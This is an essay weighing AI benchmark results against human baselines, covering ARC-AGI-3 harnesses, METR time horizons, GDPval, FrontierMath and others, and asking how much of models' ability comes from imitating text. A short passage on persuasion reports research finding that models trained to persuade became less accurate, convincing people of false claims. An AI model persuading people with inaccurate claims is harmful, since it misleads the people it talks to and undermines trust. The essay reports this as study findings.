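The best reply in the discussion is that a model can write down what it has computed. The text goes back in at the first layer, so results from the last layers become available to the early ones. If a model with 80 layers writes 1,000 tokens, a computation can pass through as many as 80,000 layers instead of 80, although each step from one token to the next must reduce the result to a single word or piece of a word.

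Byrnes answers that notes are just more text to read, like a textbook. The model still has to make sense of them with the same weights, in one pass for each new token, and he thinks no text could explain eigenvectors to it that quickly. His opponent suggests that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another explanation when one doesn't help. Byrnes therefore has to make the strong claim that no possible set of notes would work. That is hard to accept without an experiment, because written mathematics lets people use a result without repeating the steps that led to it. But this doesn't refute him, since using a result is easier than extending a field.

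Another commenter objected that the limit comes from transformers rather than from imitation. In a single pass, a transformer with $D$ layers can perform at most about $D$ successive learning steps, whether it was trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every input, has no such limit. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a huge state could in principle imitate another system's weight changes, but he doesn't believe training would ever find such a solution. If the objection is right, his argument applies more to frozen transformers than to learning from examples.

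One reader tried a small case. He trained a recurrent network to imitate UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In its usual form, UCB plays the machine with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average payout of machine $i$ so far, $n_i$ is how often the algorithm has played it, and $t$ is the total number of plays. After 50 plays, a machine tried 10 times gets a bonus of about 0.88 and one tried 40 times gets 0.44, so the algorithm keeps exploring the neglected one. The reader reports that his network trained on runs of 50 plays and continued to learn up to the 100th. So an imitator can copy a learning process and carry it somewhat further. But UCB has to remember only an average and a count for each machine, far less than a deep Q-network stores in its weights, and this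 was an informal test that nobody had reviewed.

Larger experiments are harder to interpret. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues trained transformers on records of reinforcement learning agents as they improved, a method called algorithm distillation. They reported that the transformers then improved at tasks without weight changes. Byrnes suspects that transformers trained this way learn what the agents discovered rather than how to make discoveries. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, and then wins in two, has learned how to beat that opponent. He proposes cutting off the records well before the agent masters the task and checking whether the transformer goes on to surpass the agent's recorded performance. A commenter offered a later paper as a counterexample but later conceded that its graph did not show one.

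Byrnes expects that someone will eventually solve continual learning with code that changes the weights during use. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument would not automatically cover what such a system learned later, even if it began as a perfect imitator of people.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, addresses part of this dispute. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions and no demonstrations to copy. The player has to find out by acting what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

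To set a human standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they received $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this excludes people who got stuck, it is a higher standard than an average person's performance. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, but this does not mean that every participant did.

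The score depends on how efficiently a player completes the levels, so trying every button until something works earns little. Harder levels count for more than introductory ones. The formula is inspired by a measure used in robot navigation, which gives half credit to a robot that reaches its destination by a route twice as long as necessary.

At first, every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50 percent after the launch scores were revised, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two newer models scored 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent, respectively. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same standard conditions.

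Astra also scored 99.9 percent that day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

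| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory helped Astra more than extra reasoning did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its best standard score by 34 points. The standard score depends on how well Astra manages with its own notes, while the adapter score depends on how well it plays with a memory system its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's earlier coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

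OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the standard harness understates what models can do. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six when it could retain its reasoning. The argument has some merit, because a human player remembers the reasons for the last move. The standard harness is still better for comparing companies, since it treats all their models alike.

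Later results show the same gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports figures that the foundation released on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on November 17 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), scored 70.3 percent on the standard harness and 100 percent with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2 percent. An approach that lets a model use code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done won the foundation's prize for the best paper. Outside developers have made similar claims for their own memory systems. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says that the company's software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 percent.

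### What the games settle

Astra's play is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that a language model does not change when something unexpected happens. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

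Astra's notes in the standard harness give some idea of how it learned. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. In another setup, where it could also run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find its way, then others to fight, to predict the patrols and to compare its predictions with what happened. By Sutton's own standard, this counts as making predictions about the world and then correcting them. None of this changed Astra's weights, and it would lose the lessons if it lost the notes and programs.

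The games are a much weaker test of Byrnes's argument because their rules are fixed and a player can discover them in one sitting. ARC Prize itself says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Learning what a handful of controls do is closer to his one minute than to his 100 years. The results also can't show that imitation is enough, because Astra was trained with reinforcement learning as well as human text, and no published comparison separates their effects on its play.

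### Practice that carries over to another day

Jobs require people to apply what they learned last week to a slightly different situation today. A robot test that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2026 comes closer to this. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes how nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task, in which it could develop a strategy and save instructions for itself. It then had to direct the robot in scenes with new layouts and lighting.

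GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5 points. All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry in the washing machine. They placed five dishes in total across 90 dishwasher trials.

These scores reflect both what the models learned in practice and what they already knew. To separate the two, researchers would have to test the same models on the same scenes without the practice runs. Five runs are also very little practice compared with months in a job. But the failures suggest a limit to what saved instructions can teach. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. A model can write that trick down in a sentence, but it may be much harder to write down how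 to pick up a wet plate.

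## How the best systems compare with average and expert people

To compare AI models with people, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests models, grades each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it has an even chance of success. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

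### How METR computes a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of them from leading universities, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of one, two and four hours give a result of two hours, and an attempt that fails after six hours does not count. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies on an expert's estimate. Each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

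$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes an expert time $t$, $h$ is the model's 50 percent horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half for any value of $\beta$.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80 percent horizon as 4 hours, and other reports put it closer to 3. If 16 and 4 hours were exact, $\beta$ would be 1 and the curve would give these chances:

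| Time the task takes an expert | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% |

A worker who got one-hour jobs right 94 percent of the time would get ten in a row right only about 55 percent of the time. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so the ten-minute figure is only inferred from the curve.

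A system with a success rate near 50 percent can still be consistent on many individual tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for those.

### Where METR's tasks run out

METR can locate a model's horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeats the warning in relation to Mythos Preview. In January 2026, METR had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of those (METR, 2026). The resulting uncertainty can be wide, as Lee (2026) points out in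 *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The models had not changed. METR had also moved to different testing software, but it attributes most of the difference to the tasks and to chance. (It later corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements.)

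The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

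*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of its task collection that METR published in November 2026, which has longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so "a working week" is usually how long somebody thought an expert would need, rather than how long an expert took.

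### Test tasks and work inside a company

METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who may need two hours for something that a person familiar with the project would finish much sooner. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the sample of people is small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of the tasks, none involves working with other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits on its tasks, and found that agents do worse on messier ones and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. About 38 percent of the attempts passed the projects' tests, but none of the code that METR reviewed was good enough to use without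 changes.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks at the company without help. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are much lower than METR's results would suggest for models with a horizon of a week.

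Success rates also vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

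Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google DeepMind to estimate an 80 percent horizon for real work. He estimates about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI, and he concludes that the chart badly misrepresents what models can do at work.

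Part of that gap may arise because METR and the companies base their times on people with different expertise. By one estimate that Naam cites, a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people behind METR's times. If the companies' estimates assume staff who know the project, 16 minutes at OpenAI could correspond to as much as 160 minutes on METR's scale. Adjusting by the full factor of ten would leave METR's figures three or four times too high, rather than 33 or 41 times. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of their progress. But even the smaller gap is large, and according to Faisal, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original test.

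An employer's own standard is even harder to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, a research institute. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

### Professional and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, compares models with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. The professionals, who had 14 years of experience on average, wrote tasks based on real work and produced a finished result for each, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Others in the same occupation then compared that result with a model's, without knowing which was which.

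When the test was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4. Ties count in the model's favor, so a model that was as good as the professionals and tied with them a tenth of the time would score 55 percent, not 50. Newer results are harder to check from outside, since the charts from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, reproduced in Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, use an internal second version of the test.

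The original GDPval gave the model all the files it needed and a full description of the result required. The model did not have to find out what a client wanted, respond to criticism or revise its work. But the test compared the model with each professional only in that person's own field, so the model got no credit for its breadth.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month later, produced a very different result. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in areas such as architecture, animation, video and game design. The average project had taken a person almost 29 hours. Human evaluators compared each AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects.

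GPT-5 won or tied 38.8 percent of comparisons in GDPval but completed only 1.7 percent of the freelance projects. The projects were several times as long as GDPval's tasks, and many required the agent to judge by eye or ear whether a video or a piece of music was right. An agent could also do most of a project well and still fail because one file was missing or would not open. GPT-5 and Manus date from 2025, so their scores are better evidence of the gap between the two kinds of work than of what current models can do.

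The Remote Labor Index also sets people's success rate at 100 percent by design, because it includes only projects that a freelancer finished. Freelancers sometimes miss a deadline or deliver work that the client rejects, and a fair estimate of human reliability would need to include those projects.

### Partial credit for using a computer

In OSWorld, a test from 2024, an agent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed about 72 percent of them, while the best model at the time completed 12 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 75 percent on a revised version in March 2026. That puts it level with educated people who are new to the software, which is a lower standard than matching someone who uses a spreadsheet program every day.

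Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, distinguishes full completion from partial credit, and the two can differ enormously. If every task has ten steps and an agent always completes nine, it scores 90 percent in partial credit and 0 percent in full completions. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, and a person could perhaps finish the last step. But an agent that does everything required to pay an invoice except send the payment leaves the supplier unpaid.

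Computer use lagged well behind programming in 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from other groups' tests and found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and reasoning, though growing at a similar rate. Self-driving improved more slowly. These fields differ so much that an average across them would be a poor measure of any one.

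### Mathematics and persuasion

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in its hardest part, Tier 4, each of which could take a specialist weeks to solve. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

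No group of people has taken Tier 4 under the same conditions, but Epoch held a contest in 2025 on 23 of the easier FrontierMath problems. About 40 mathematicians and strong students competed in eight teams, with four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved about 19 percent of the problems, and all the teams together solved about 35 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22 percent, so whether it beat humans depends on whether the comparison is with the average team or all eight combined. Mathematicians also have more time and narrower specialties in real research than in a contest, so 35 percent is a low estimate of what the profession can do.

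Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can check. A high score therefore shows that a model can find such answers, but not whether it can choose a question worth asking.

Researchers can measure persuasion by its effect on people, even though it has no correct answers to score against. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with two groups of experts, debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations.

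However, people can be persuaded of something false. In an earlier study of political conversations, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A debate champion or a charity's canvasser also has a reputation to protect, which counts of changed minds or donations don't measure.

### Work that requires judgment about what to do

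Research combines steps that a program can check with choices that it cannot. Kirgis and colleagues separated the two in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two AI research papers that were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. This is a high standard, since they had spent months on the same questions and knew which answer they had found convincing. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but the engineering alone would have counted as a success on many tests.

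METR's November update supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers had models design new tests of AI and considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. A trend is hard to estimate because there are only a few such tasks.

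METR has also compared agents with experts by cost, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Over almost two years, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1 percent improvement took 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500.

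Six models then tried to improve on a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 percent. Two older models made no real progress. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4 percent. The models were better value than people only for small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best model, because they found the easy improvements quickly and then slowed down. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of their ideas were usable but that many were not very original.

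METR stresses that these estimates of the human costs are rough. The contributors were also unusually skilled and had chosen the contest as a hobby. An average programmer might have spent $10,000 worth of time and found nothing, and the same agents would look far better compared with that programmer.

Systems can also fail at loosely specified work by misunderstanding the request. Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback he had seen was negative. User complaints are a biased sample, because satisfied people post less. But they describe a failure that tests can't detect when the instructions state exactly what the user wants.

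### Which people the scores refer to

OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in the top 10 percent. Eric Martínez reexamined that claim in 2024, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. The top 10 percent came from a February exam, which many people take because they failed in July. He estimated where the same score would fall in other groups:

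| People GPT-4 is compared with | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th |
| July test-takers | Below 69th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd |
| People who passed | About 48th |

GPT-4 therefore scored slightly below the median of the people who went on to practice law, and at about the 15th percentile of that group on the essays. None of these groups represents the average adult, who has not studied law and would almost certainly fail the exam.

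*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 published human baselines and found that many had too few participants or described them too poorly to support a comparison with models. The paper recommends that researchers first choose which population to compare with the model, such as all adults or licensed accountants, and then recruit from it. People and models should get equivalent instructions, tools and time. Researchers should also report how many people took part, what motivated them and how uncertain their average score is.

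METR does fairly well by these standards on instructions and tools, and it says plainly who its contractors are. But its scale doesn't measure what share of experts a model can beat. Experts in the original study failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and METR leaves those failures out when it calculates how long the tasks take. If the people who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded, the tasks are longer than METR's figures suggest, and the horizons are too short. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the tasks biases the horizons in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

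Almost all these tests use experts or other selected people, so they provide little direct evidence about how models compare with the average adult. Most adults could not do even the shortest of METR's programming tasks, and a model far below a professional mathematician may still be far above nearly everyone else. Comparing models with average people is more informative for things most people can do, such as learning an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3 or tidying a living room. An expert baseline would add little for these tasks, and failures on them by a machine that can prove theorems are more surprising.

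### How much of this comes from imitation

The strongest models' scores come partly from reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of reasoning. There seems to be no public comparison of pretrained-only and fully trained versions of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos Preview on any of the tests above, though some exist for older models.

In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4's performance before and after further training on multiple-choice questions from a range of academic and professional exams. After seeing a few sample questions and answers that showed the format, the pretrained model averaged 73.7 percent. After further training, which included reinforcement learning from people's judgments of its answers, it averaged 74.0 percent. Nearly all of its ability to answer these questions had therefore come from predicting text. This is probably the clearest evidence that imitation alone can reach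 the level of educated test-takers, at least where the task is to recall and apply what people have written down.

On the AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition exam, by contrast, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from the equivalent of about 2 correct answers to between 10 and 11. The high school students who qualify for the exam typically solve about 5, so the pretrained model started below the typical qualifier and ended well above after reinforcement learning. Even if the pretrained model could already find those solutions occasionally, training on human text alone did not enable it to find them reliably.

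Training beyond imitation also improved persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. The models had already learned to hold a conversation from human examples and earlier training, so this figure measures only what the further training added.

METR's chart includes a few models that relied almost entirely on pretraining. One of them, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. But GPT-2 was tiny by current standards and was trained on far less text, so the increase from two seconds to 16 hours reflects both more imitation and everything developers have added since.

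The software around a model also affects its performance. METR ran the same tasks with two versions of its testing software, which give the model different prompts and tools. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the first version and 6.0 with the second, and o3 had 94 and 78 minutes. Both models had significantly higher average scores with the first version, while three other models showed no significant difference. These effects are much smaller than those in ARC-AGI-3, where changing how GPT-6 Astra's memory worked raised its score at maximum reasoning by 36 points. The learned parameters stayed the same in both cases.

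The inference budget, the amount of computing a model may use during a test, also complicates the comparison. A reasoning model that works through thousands of tokens differs from a pretrained model that writes a short answer in the computing it uses as well as in its training. Researchers could give both the same budget, but a model that has not learned to use a long chain of reasoning may waste most of it. The fairest comparison would show how each version's score rises as its budget grows, as the tests with repeated attempts do for mathematics.

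The uneven results offer some indirect evidence. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and Newsroom America credits it with the gains in programming and mathematics. Models have come closest to experts, or passed them, in these areas. Choosing a research direction is harder to reward because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Models depend more on human text for this skill, and they still fall short of experts.

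A lack of reward may not be the only reason, since text also records judgment poorly. The volunteers who sped up training in the contest told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, while the public record lists the 82 improvements they found. A model trained on that record can learn what the volunteers ended up with, but little about how they decided which ideas to try and when to give one up.
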